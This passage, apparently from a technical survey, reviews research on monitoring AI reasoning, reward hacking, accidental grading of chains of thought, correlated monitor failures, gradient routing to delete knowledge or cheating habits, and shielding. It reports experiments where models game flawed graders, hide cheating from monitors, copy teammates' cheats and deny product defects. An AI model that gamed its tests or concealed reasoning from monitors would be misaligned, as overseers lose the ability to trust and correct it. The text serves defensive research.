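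Reasoning can also help to predict the answer without helping a monitor. If O is the answer and Y depends only on the prompt and the answer, then

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|X,Y)

The information that the reasoning carries about the answer can be divided into information about cheating and information about everything else. For example, a coding agent's reasoning might reveal which language and variable names it will use but not whether the program cheats.

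A real monitor can do worse than the best possible one for two reasons. It may be unable to predict from the model's reasoning what the model will do, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap. It may also fail to recognize cheating even when it can predict what the model will do, which they call elicitation error. A copy of the watched model has no information gap, because it responds to the reasoning exactly as the original does, but it is also the least independent guard a developer could choose.

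### Reasoning that became less informative without a guard

Anwar and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter models on three tasks with flawed grading. In the coding task, a program had to pass two visible tests, and a hidden third test checked whether the solution was general. In the mathematics task, the grader accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. In the third task, the model had to translate mathematical statements into the proof language Lean, but the grader checked only the syntax, so an empty statement could pass.

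When models were trained with only a task reward, which did not depend on the monitor or the reasoning, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply in mathematics and Lean. The models wrote what looked like genuine work and then gave an answer that exploited the grader. When the reward also favored reasoning that the monitor judged honest, the monitor's accuracy fell further in mathematics and Lean, and it also fell in coding. In coding, the model cheated less for about 400 steps, then resumed cheating, and the monitor failed to detect it.

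The researchers made cheating easy for the models to discover by first training the coding model on a few examples of it and putting hints in the mathematics prompts. The experiments therefore show what can happen once a model cheats, but not how often an ordinary model would start cheating. They do refute the idea that keeping the guard out of the reward is enough to preserve its accuracy.

To counter this, Anwar and colleagues added a reward for reasoning that is informative about the answer. For each prompt, the model writes 16 pairs of reasoning and answer. The reward for a pair with reasoning z and answer o is based on

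log π(o | x, z) − log [average of π(o | x, zₖ) over all 16 reasoning texts zₖ]

where π is the probability the model gives to the answer. If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average across all 16, the difference is log 4, or 1.39 nats. If all 16 texts make the answer equally likely, it is zero. This needs no labels that identify cheating.

The new reward kept the monitor accurate even while the model was also learning to satisfy the monitor. The model stopped cheating in coding and never started in mathematics. In Lean, it cheated less but didn't stop, and the monitor's accuracy held up less well.

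Another language model rated how completely each model's reasoning explained its answer, from 0 to 4.

| Reward | Coding | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and informative reasoning | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Such ratings have a weakness, because an explanation can look complete and still be misleading. In mathematics, the model trained to satisfy the monitor scored 3.27, almost as high as the best model, although the monitor's accuracy had fallen most on that model.

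A model could hack the new reward by repeating its answer in the reasoning, which makes the answer more predictable. In a test on a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, 3.8% of the reasoning texts contained the answer at least twice. This rose to 55.1% when the prompt mentioned that the grader favored reasoning that made the answer predictable. A judge model classified only about 1% of cases as deliberate gaming, and Anwar and colleagues conclude that the problem is small. The increase in repetition suggests that the problem could grow in models that have information about how their graders work.

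### Restoring a monitor's view

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (October 2026) asked whether training could repair a coding model that cheated on most tasks and hid it from the monitor. They rewarded only informative reasoning, concentrating on the least informative texts, and did not use the monitor's verdicts.

The main version also penalized the model for changing which answers follow from a given reasoning text. Without this penalty, a model could become more predictable by giving ordinary words a private meaning, as the two CycleGAN networks gave private meanings to faint patterns in a map.

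| Model | Programs that cheat | Correct programs | Cheats flagged | Other programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| With the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the penalty, the share of programs that cheat without being flagged fell from about 85% to 17%. The monitor still missed almost two-thirds of the remaining cheats, so most of this improvement came from less cheating rather than better detection. About a quarter of the programs failed even the visible tests, up from 2.5%, presumably because the model attempted more tasks honestly.

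The method also worked on gpt-oss-120b after researchers used invented documents to teach it to hide product defects from customers. The documents also described a monitor that read the model's reasoning, with the threat of a shutdown if it found signs of concealment. The model's reasoning became less revealing, even though no reward had ever been applied to it. So information about a guard can have some of the same effects as training against it.

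| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Denies a defect that exists | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Monitor flags the denial | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Shorter reasoning can have a similar effect. Training gpt-oss-120b to reason more briefly lowered its monitorability rating on science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The repair recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the savings in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

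Researchers had deliberately made all of these models worse. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the repair would work on failures that arise naturally in stronger models, or last through further training against a monitor.

### Graders that read reasoning by mistake

Some developers try to keep graders from reading a model's reasoning during training, so that rewards don't teach the model what to leave out of its reasoning. This barrier depends on developers setting up a great many training tasks correctly, and it has failed at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

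*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes three cases at Anthropic. In the most recent, a technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, near the end of its training. The reasoning of the earlier Claude Opus 4 was exposed because priorities were unclear about whether to avoid such exposure.

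Redwood argues that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the 8% error. If the samples are independent, the chance of including at least one affected input is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or 99.98%. For an error that affects 0.01% of inputs, the chance is about 1%. Redwood also suggests an automatic test: change only the reasoning in a training example and check whether the reward changes.

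The same article praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. OpenAI then built a system to look for it and found that graders had read the reasoning in some of the training of its recent models, including 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. The affected graders gave about the same rewards with and without access to the reasoning, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its score, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

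Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed with OpenAI. The evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern caused by the news. It rules out a large effect, but not a small one on something rare and important.

The review gives a hypothetical example in which the model mentions a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader lowers the reward only in those cases. Training might then teach the model to stop mentioning the goal, and the average scores would hardly change. The reviewer thought it plausible but unlikely (roughly 3%) that the training had suppressed signs of harmful goals or something similarly concerning.

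In this example, the grader would penalize the reasoning in 0.1% of 1.5% of attempts, or 15 in a million. The review mistakenly gives ten times that figure and argues that even such a small fraction of OpenAI's training could exceed the training in almost all published experiments. The correct figure weakens this argument but doesn't refute it, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how large its training runs are.

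The review also warns against focusing only on accidental grading. Developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones, which can pass on uninformative reasoning. Rewarding the final answer can also change the reasoning, as the mathematics and Lean tasks showed. Either effect might matter more than a small amount of accidental grading.

### How well models control their reasoning text

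A model that could choose what to write in its reasoning could also deliberately hide something from a monitor, even without being trained to. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* measured this ability with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase letters. The 13 models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Telling the models that they were being monitored raised the rate only slightly.

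Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell with longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning. In one open model, reinforcement learning reduced control by more than a factor of ten.

This is reassuring about deliberate concealment in the models tested, which predate GPT-6, but much less so about concealment that training produces. The agents in the earlier experiments didn't need to follow an instruction about their reasoning, because the reward changed the weights that produced that reasoning. OpenAI likewise warns that direct training pressure could reduce monitorability even if models have little control over their reasoning.

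Evidence from large commercial models is mixed. In 2025, OpenAI ran 13 monitorability tests on two of its largest reinforcement learning runs and found no material loss of monitorability. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one while being easier to monitor, though it needed more computation. The tests covered only two runs, and OpenAI did not rule out a decline at larger scales.

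By December 2026, there were signs that monitors could learn less from models' written reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Neither finding shows that the models hide anything.

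### Whether separate guards fail independently

A second guard is a common remedy for the first one's mistakes. How much it helps depends on how much their misses overlap. If each guard misses 10% of cheats and the correlation between their misses is ρ, they both miss a fraction 0.01 + 0.09ρ of cheats.

| Correlation between misses | Cheats that both guards miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
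| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

This quantifies Sawaf's proposed condition about independent failures. At a correlation of 0.5, the second guard catches less than half of what the first misses, whereas an independent guard would catch 90%.

Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. The mistakes of larger and more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies. These were mostly test questions, so the figures don't directly measure how often two guards miss the same cheat.

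Training one model on another's outputs can also create unintended similarities when both started from the same weights. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference, such as a liking for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists developed the same preference, although the lists never mentioned owls. The effect generally disappeared when the two models started from different weights. A guard that starts from the same weights as the model it monitors and trains on that model's outputs might therefore pick up some of the traits it is supposed to detect.

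Two guards' errors can also stop being independent during training. The guards may miss different cheats at first, but if both verdicts are in the reward, training favors the few cheats that both miss. Engineers therefore need to measure the correlation between the guards' errors again on the trained model's outputs.

Separate agents can fail together even if training changes none of them, because they read the same text. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave fixed-weight AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking a rule in their instructions. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code, and 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat in it also cheated. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated.

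In one experiment, a guard judged each submission before it appeared in the record. The guard was the same model as the agents, gpt-5.6-luna, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The guard limited which code the system accepted, but other agents could still read the rejected submissions. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labeled as rejected, 59 cheated as well. The same model recognized cheats when reviewing code but often cheated when writing it.

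It is unclear how much of this the rejected cheats caused. Vaid describes no comparison group for this experiment, and in other experiments the rate of cheating with an empty record ranged from 0% to 44%, with the highest rate under instructions that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. The evidence for the effect of accepted cheats is much stronger, because Vaid varied only the record or its labels and repeated the comparison many times.

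Agents based on a different model can behave very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This suggests a guard from another developer could help, but the advantage may not hold across versions. Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

### Monitors that read internal activity

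If models write down less of their reasoning, a monitor can instead read the numbers inside the network as it runs. One simple tool is a probe, like those used to find the Sokoban agent's plans. Another tool translates the numbers into sentences.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built such a translator from two language models trained together. One describes the internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct it from that description. The reward depends only on how accurate the reconstruction is, so the two models could in principle develop a private code.

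In practice, the descriptions were readable and became more informative during training. Both models started as copies of the one they describe, which probably favored ordinary language. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods, which was necessary because nothing in the training rewards true descriptions.

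According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. But the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense, and a full account of how a model works has been hard to get. These monitors also need the same separation from training as monitors of written reasoning, because rewarding a model for passing them would favor internal activity that they misread.

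## Confining knowledge to removable modules by choosing which weights learn

A monitor has to detect dangerous knowledge every time a model uses it. Deleting the knowledge would remove that need, but an ordinary language model spreads what it learns across all its weights, so there is no separate part to delete. Sparse wiring alone doesn't reliably make modules specialize, but developers can use a technique called gradient routing to choose which weights learn from which data.

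### Predicting with all the weights, updating only some

In ordinary training, each example updates every weight that helped to process it. Gradient routing multiplies the update by a number α that depends on both the weight and the kind of data:

w ← w − η · α(w, data) · ∂L/∂w

Here w is a weight, η is the step size and ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss. The weight learns normally when α = 1 and doesn't change when α = 0. The forward pass is unaffected, so a weight that can't learn from an example still contributes to the prediction for it.

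Suppose a model's output is (g + m)·x, where g is a general weight and m is a removable one, and the correct output on virology data is 6x. If both weights start at zero, ordinary training moves each to 3, so deleting m removes only half of what was learned. If α is 0 for g on virology data, g doesn't learn from that data, so m has to reach 6 alone and deleting it removes everything learned from that data. g can still learn from all the other data, which a permanently frozen weight couldn't do.

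### From separate experts to routed gradients

An earlier approach, *DEMix Layers* (2021), gave each domain its own sub-network, or expert, within a language model. Developers could add, mix or remove these experts after training. The approach needs reliable labels, because an unlabeled virology paper goes to another expert and the virology expert never learns from it.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let general weights and removable ones work on the same text. In one experiment, they confined the learning signal for the word "California" to a single number in the activity passed between a model's layers. After training, that number was also closely tied to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed. Routing a few labeled examples could therefore also capture related material.

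Deleting the routed part often damaged the rest of the model. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words such as "virus" and "vaccine" to a set of neurons in a model with 0.7 billion parameters (weights), then deleted those neurons. The loss rose by 1.69 on a set of biology texts and by 1.94 on general text. The removal became selective only after brief repair training on general text. After that repair and further training on two of the biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology and 0.03 higher on general text.

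In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduced this damage in two ways. First, they calculated all gradients normally and then discarded those for the general weights. Cloud and colleagues' earlier method had blocked error signals as they passed back through the network, which also distorted the gradients of other weights. Second, Shilov and colleagues switched off the removable part while the model trained on some of the general text, so the rest of the model learned to work without it.

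They tested this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. After removing the biology knowledge, they fine-tuned the model on biology again and counted the steps it needed to match a model trained on everything. One comparison method, RMU, is a form of unlearning that corrupts a fully trained model's internal activity on the unwanted subject.

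| Method | Steps to recover biology |
|---|---|
| RMU | 50 |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 |
| Gradient routing | 350 |

Gradient routing slowed general learning by about 5%, and a weaker model might also relearn biology more slowly. When Shilov and colleagues corrected for this, the routed model's recovery matched that of a model trained without the biology articles. This was still far slower than recovery from RMU.

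### One virology batch and one general batch

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the technique to several removable modules in one model, using a method called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. In the 800-million-parameter version, each of the 24 layers has 6,400 general neurons and four added groups of 640 neurons each. The groups are for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stands in for specialized code. Each module consists of one subject's neurons across all the layers.

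Suppose a training batch contains papers about how the herpes virus lies dormant. In every layer, the general neurons and the virology neurons process the text, and the network adds their outputs. The other three modules are off. In the backward pass, the virology neurons always update. The general weights, which include the attention layers and the general neurons, update with 50% probability.

When a batch contains cooking websites, the general weights make the predictions and always learn from the text. In a fifth of these batches, one randomly chosen module is also active and learns. This prepares the general weights to work with or without a module.

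A developer can remove the model's knowledge of virology after training by deleting the virology neurons from every layer. Four modules can each be kept or deleted, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the basic idea as freezing the general weights whenever the model learns from sensitive text. The experiments froze them only part of the time because always freezing them makes the whole model somewhat worse.

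### What a compute ratio means

Roland and colleagues compared each model with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data. For model M and subject D, the compute ratio is

CR(M, D) = (baseline steps needed to match M's loss on D) / (baseline steps needed to reach its own final loss on D)

Suppose the baseline trained for 10,000 steps. If a model without its virology module predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did after 6,000 steps, its compute ratio on virology is 0.6. Ideally, the ratio is at least 1 for subjects the model should keep and 0 for those it should lose.

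Loss falls quickly at first and then very slowly, so the last 40% of training may change little. A ratio of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that 40% of the knowledge is gone. If loss is proportional to the number of steps to the power −0.1, for example, that ratio corresponds to a loss only about 5% higher than the baseline's.

### Removing a topic from children's stories

The first test used two million short, computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues trained a model with 26 million parameters so that its knowledge of four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, could be removed. When a story began with a strange whirring noise outside a boy's house, the model with its alien module wrote about a small glowing alien. Without the module, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields.

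The researchers compared GRAM with four alternatives: data filtering, LoRA, MaxEnt and DEMix. Data filtering trains each version of the model from scratch without the unwanted topics. The LoRA version trains a model on the general stories, freezes it, and then trains a small removable adapter for each topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted topics. To test whether the knowledge was really gone, the researchers fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on stories about the removed topics. The table gives the compute ratios.

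| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The filtered models are the comparison for the other rows. They were trained without alien stories, yet they reached 0.78 because stories about other topics teach most of what a model needs to predict one. Fine-tuning raised their ratio by 0.09, which can only be new learning. GRAM's ratio rose by the same amount, so its recovery is not evidence of hidden knowledge. MaxEnt's ratio returned almost to the baseline, which suggests that the method had suppressed the knowledge without removing it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering, likewise concludes that methods applied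 after training typically fail to remove unwanted knowledge thoroughly.

LoRA has a lower ratio on removed topics, but its ratio on general stories is lower too, so this doesn't mean it is better at removal. For GRAM, filtering and LoRA, the ratio on removed topics is a little over 80% of the ratio on general stories. DEMix did badly at everything. Roland and colleagues explain that its experts don't share a large network, so each has to learn basic language from its own small share of the stories.

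Changing how often the general weights learn from the removable topics shows which part of GRAM's design does the work.

| General weights learn from | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removable-topic batches | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 30% of them (the main version) | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| All of them | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

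In the last row, each topic still has its own module, but the general weights also learn everything. After fine-tuning, this model recovers about as fully as the one treated with MaxEnt. A separate module does little unless training also limits what the other weights learn.

### Sensitive science in larger models

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens for each of the four sensitive subjects. The general text included ordinary scientific papers, so if a model did badly on virology papers without its virology module, an unfamiliar format wouldn't be the reason.

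GRAM, LoRA and data filtering again performed about equally on general text and on kept and removed subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, for up to 200 passes, and used the best result. The three methods resisted relearning about equally well, while the MaxEnt model recovered to near the baseline on the removed subjects. Filtering needed a separate training run for each of the five versions, so it required five times as much training as the other methods.

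LoRA does well here because it creates much the same boundary by training in a different order. Its general weights are frozen before training on the sensitive text begins, so they can't learn from it. GRAM did better when several modules were active together. With all four modules on, it performed as well on virology as with the virology module alone, although training had never combined them. With all four LoRA adapters on, performance fell in every subject.

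Results were similar across seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models were trained on more text, with the amount of sensitive text fixed at 1% of the general text. With all three methods, larger models fell further behind the baseline on removed subjects, and the removed knowledge was harder to recover. The two largest sizes had only one training run each.

Part of the improvement in resistance comes from how the researchers tested it. The attacker always had half a million tokens per subject, which is about a fifth of the smallest GRAM model's training data on each subject but only about 0.2% of the largest model's. Roland and colleagues expected recovery to fall for this reason, and they warn that an attacker with much more data should recover some of the knowledge even from a filtered model.

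The compute ratio also compares each model with a baseline of its own size. Roland and colleagues point out that in absolute terms, the larger models are still better at the removed skills than the smaller ones. So a growing gap between model and baseline doesn't guarantee that a large model falls below any fixed level of danger.

### When half the labels are missing

Nobody can label a whole training set perfectly, so Roland and colleagues simulated missing labels by removing half of them at random, and trained 400-million-parameter models. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabeled text as general text. GRAM switched on all its modules for that text and let every weight learn from it. The table gives the compute ratios with all four sensitive subjects removed.

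| Method | General text | Removed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |

Filtering is usually the standard for judging other removal methods, but here the filtered model learned from every sensitive text that lacked a label. GRAM's general weights could also learn from those texts, but learned much less from them.

Cloud and colleagues proposed an explanation they call absorption. Labeled examples build useful features in the module. Those features already predict part of an unlabeled example on the same subject, so the general weights have less error to learn from.

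Suppose labeled and unlabeled virology examples alternate. The labeled ones update only the weight m, while the unlabeled ones update both m and the weight g. With very small steps, m grows twice as fast as g, so m ends at 4 and g at 2. Deleting m leaves 2 of the original total of 6. With filtering, there is no m, and g eventually reaches 6 from the unlabeled examples alone.

Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the removable knowledge. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the Spanish part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The general weights had therefore learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from less than 1% of the unlabeled text. Even with no routing applied, Spanish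 text produced larger relative updates in the Spanish part than in the general weights, as would be expected from absorption.

These updates are only indirect evidence, and Roland and colleagues have not tested whether absorption explains GRAM's result. They also removed labels at random, but a real classifier might consistently miss one kind of document, such as chemistry papers that explain how to make a toxin. The module might then never develop the features needed to absorb such papers.

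### What deletion leaves behind

After a module is removed, a model can use its general knowledge to rebuild some of what the module held. For example, a model that has learned about cells, proteins and infections can work out part of virology without any virology papers, and better reasoning would let it work out more. Anthropic notes that some dangerous skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method, including filtering, to separate them.

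A user can also put the missing facts into the prompt. Earlier research found that data filtering is vulnerable to this, and Shilov and colleagues expect gradient routing to be equally vulnerable. Deleting the module limits the knowledge left in the weights, but the model can still use a virology textbook included in the prompt.

Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predict text, so they did not show whether a model without its module fails at a practical task such as planning an experiment. They also did not turn a GRAM model into a chatbot. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning would change the model again, and how to do this without weakening the separation is an open question. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026), which studied experts trained separately on different subjects, found that changing a model's behavior at these stages required adapting the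 layers that all experts share. If those layers learn from answers about viruses, some of the removed knowledge could return. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

### Isolating a goal or a habit

One of the original motives for the method was that it might also isolate what a model tries to do. In the talk *Gradient Routing*, Turner (2024) described a model that learns to help with research but also learns enough human psychology to manipulate its users. Ideally, developers could keep the first ability and remove the second.

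Cloud and colleagues tried to separate two goals in an agent that moved around a grid of 25 squares. The grid contained a diamond and a ghost, and the agent was supposed to reach only the diamond. In some episodes but not others, the trainers could tell which of the two it had reached, and the agent could see beforehand whether they would be able to. An agent trained with ordinary rewards learned to avoid the ghost when the trainers could tell and to go to a nearby ghost when they couldn't.

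The routed agent had one expert for each goal. In labeled episodes, training updated only the expert for the square the agent had reached. After training, the researchers used only the diamond expert. With labels for 5% of squares, this expert did about as well as the other methods with six times as many labels. The grid world had two clearly defined goals that an agent could pursue separately, which may not be true of a language model's goals.

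*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to reward hacking in language models. Its method, GRAFT, adds two adapters to a frozen model, one to keep and one to delete. When a monitor flags an attempt as cheating, only the removable adapter learns from it. Both adapters learn from all other attempts, including cheats that the monitor missed. The monitor never changes the reward, so training doesn't favor cheats that the monitor misses.

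When the monitor flags a cheat, the removable adapter gets a double-strength update to make up for the other adapter, which doesn't learn from that cheat. Without the doubling, the model would learn flagged cheats more slowly than unflagged ones, and the monitor would still act as a hidden penalty.

The main experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter model on number puzzles. The model had to return a solution and the test that checked it, so it could cheat by returning a test that always passes, by deleting the rule that each number may appear only once, or by replacing the puzzle with an easier one. The monitor recognized only the tests that always pass.

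| Training | Attempts that cheat |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged cheats | about 26% |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | about 22% |
| GRAFT, removable adapter deleted | 1.6% |

Under the penalty, the model stopped using cheats that the monitor could see and learned to delete the rule instead. With GRAFT, the model used always-passing tests in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were active, but hardly cheated after the researchers deleted one of the adapters. Its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's on a version of the puzzles without opportunities to cheat.

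The model never took up the cheats that the monitor missed, probably because it was already earning full rewards from a cheat it had learned, so this result doesn't show that the removable adapter absorbed them. But in some smaller experiments, models did use undetectable cheats throughout training, and deleting the adapter still reduced their use. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak because their early tests did not find the clear difference in updates that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

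The adapter contained more than one trick for cheating. On a different set of programming problems, the model with both adapters cheated in 39.6% of attempts, mostly by writing the expected answers directly into its program, which the training puzzles had not allowed. Deleting the adapter reduced cheating to 9.9%, slightly below the starting model's 11.5%. But when the researchers changed the prompt format further, the tendency to cheat appeared in only one of five variants.

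They also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained cheating. Only a fifth of the cheating sessions had labels. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model never did so after GRAFT, while a model trained only on honest sessions cheated on about 30%. Zero in 99 is compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3%, and each method had only one training run. When the models weren't told to cheat, most methods did about equally well.

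GRAFT fails if the model cheats so often that it produces no honest attempts to learn from. Useful skills can also end up in the removable adapter and be lost when it is removed. Some simpler methods solved more tasks. When only half of the number puzzles allowed cheating, GRAFT did no better than inoculation prompting, where the model is instructed to behave badly during training but not afterwards.

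*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) uses a similar approach. It trains one adapter on the unwanted trait alone and freezes it, then trains a second adapter beside it on data that show both wanted and unwanted traits. Because the first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. Developers then delete the first adapter. An accompanying post, *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*, cites evidence that a trait can seem to disappear after such treatments but return when the prompt contains a certain trigger. A low rate of bad behavior in ordinary tests therefore doesn't prove that the remaining weights are free of the trait.

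A disposition may also be older than the training that brings it out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studied models that misbehave broadly after training on a narrow kind of bad example, and traced the misbehavior to patterns of activity the models had before that training. Editing the weights to remove one such pattern did not help, because adding it back artificially restored the behavior at the same strength. Routing applied during later training can confine only what the model learns at that stage. To confine an older disposition, developers would have to route from the start of pretraining and would need labels for text that teaches something like deceit, which appears in novels, news and history as well as in fraud manuals.

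## Limits enforced by ordinary software outside the model

How well gradient routing confines knowledge depends on how training turns out, but ordinary software can set limits that don't. People write file permissions, sandboxes, type checks and shields, and gradient descent doesn't change them. The model behind such a limit can learn anything, but it can act only in the ways the software allows.

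### A guarantee that covers every policy

Testing a trained model shows how that model behaved in the test. A program that checks every action can support a much broader statement:

for every policy π, every run of π behind the checker satisfies the rule φ

A limit enforced by software outside the model applies to any policy that training produces, even one that keeps trying to break the rule. But it works only if the checker receives the true state of the world, every action passes through the checker (complete mediation), and the rule matches what its designers intended.

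A limit on bank transfers doesn't achieve complete mediation if the agent can also pay with a company card saved in an online shop. The agents in separate sandboxes found a similar unchecked route when they communicated through a shared package service.

A shield is a checker that also accounts for what could happen after an action. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how to compute one for a learning agent. Engineers write the rule in a formal logic and supply a simplified model of how the environment can change. An algorithm treats the problem as a game between the agent and the environment, and finds every state from which the agent can keep obeying the rule whatever moves the environment makes. The shield blocks any action that might take the agent out of this set of states.

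### A robot beside a pit

A robot on the following grid can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. On ice, any move may fail, in which case the robot slides down one cell. The robot must never enter the pit.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Floor | Floor | Floor |
| B | Floor | Ice | Floor |
| C | Floor | Pit | Floor |

The algorithm starts with the eight cells outside the pit and removes any cell where no action is certain to keep the robot in the remaining cells. It removes B2, because every action there may put the robot in the pit. Each of the other seven cells has at least one action that is certain to keep the robot within the seven, so the algorithm stops. The shield blocks five of the 28 actions available in these cells.

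| Cell | Blocked move | Where it would lead |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | Down | Ice |
| B1 | Right | Ice |
| B3 | Left | Ice |
| C1 | Right | Pit |
| C3 | Left | Pit |

If the robot starts in one of the seven cells, every allowed move keeps it within those seven, so it never enters the pit. The proof doesn't depend on how the robot chooses its moves, so it holds for every policy.

Which moves the shield must block depends on the map. If A2 were icy too, a robot there could slide onto B2 and then into the pit. The correct shield would also have to block moves into A2, and the robot could never cross from the left column to the right.

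A single wrong sensor reading also invalidates the result. If the robot is in A2 but the sensor reports A1, the shield allows it to move down, because moving down from A1 is safe. The robot then lands on the ice, where no move is certain to avoid the pit. Training can lead the robot to exploit such errors even though it can't change the shield. If the sensor misreads A2 only when the robot arrives from the right, and crossing the ice saves time, training may favor arriving from the right.

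Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate planning ahead with a water tank that holds 100 liters and must never overflow. Water flows in at up to 2 liters a second, and once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 liters.

They also trained a simulated car to drive around a block. The car with a shield never crashed, and it learned faster than the car without one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

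A shield can block an action without teaching the agent to avoid it. When the shield replaces an unsafe action, the trainers can give the agent the reward that the replacement earned, but then training does not discourage the unsafe choice. They can instead penalize the original choice, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that unsafe actions may remain in the final policy, so the shield has to stay on after training.

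### When some risk is unavoidable

In many real environments, almost every action carries some tiny risk, and a shield that demands certainty may block nearly everything. Newer shields allow a limited probability of failure. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action a in state s as

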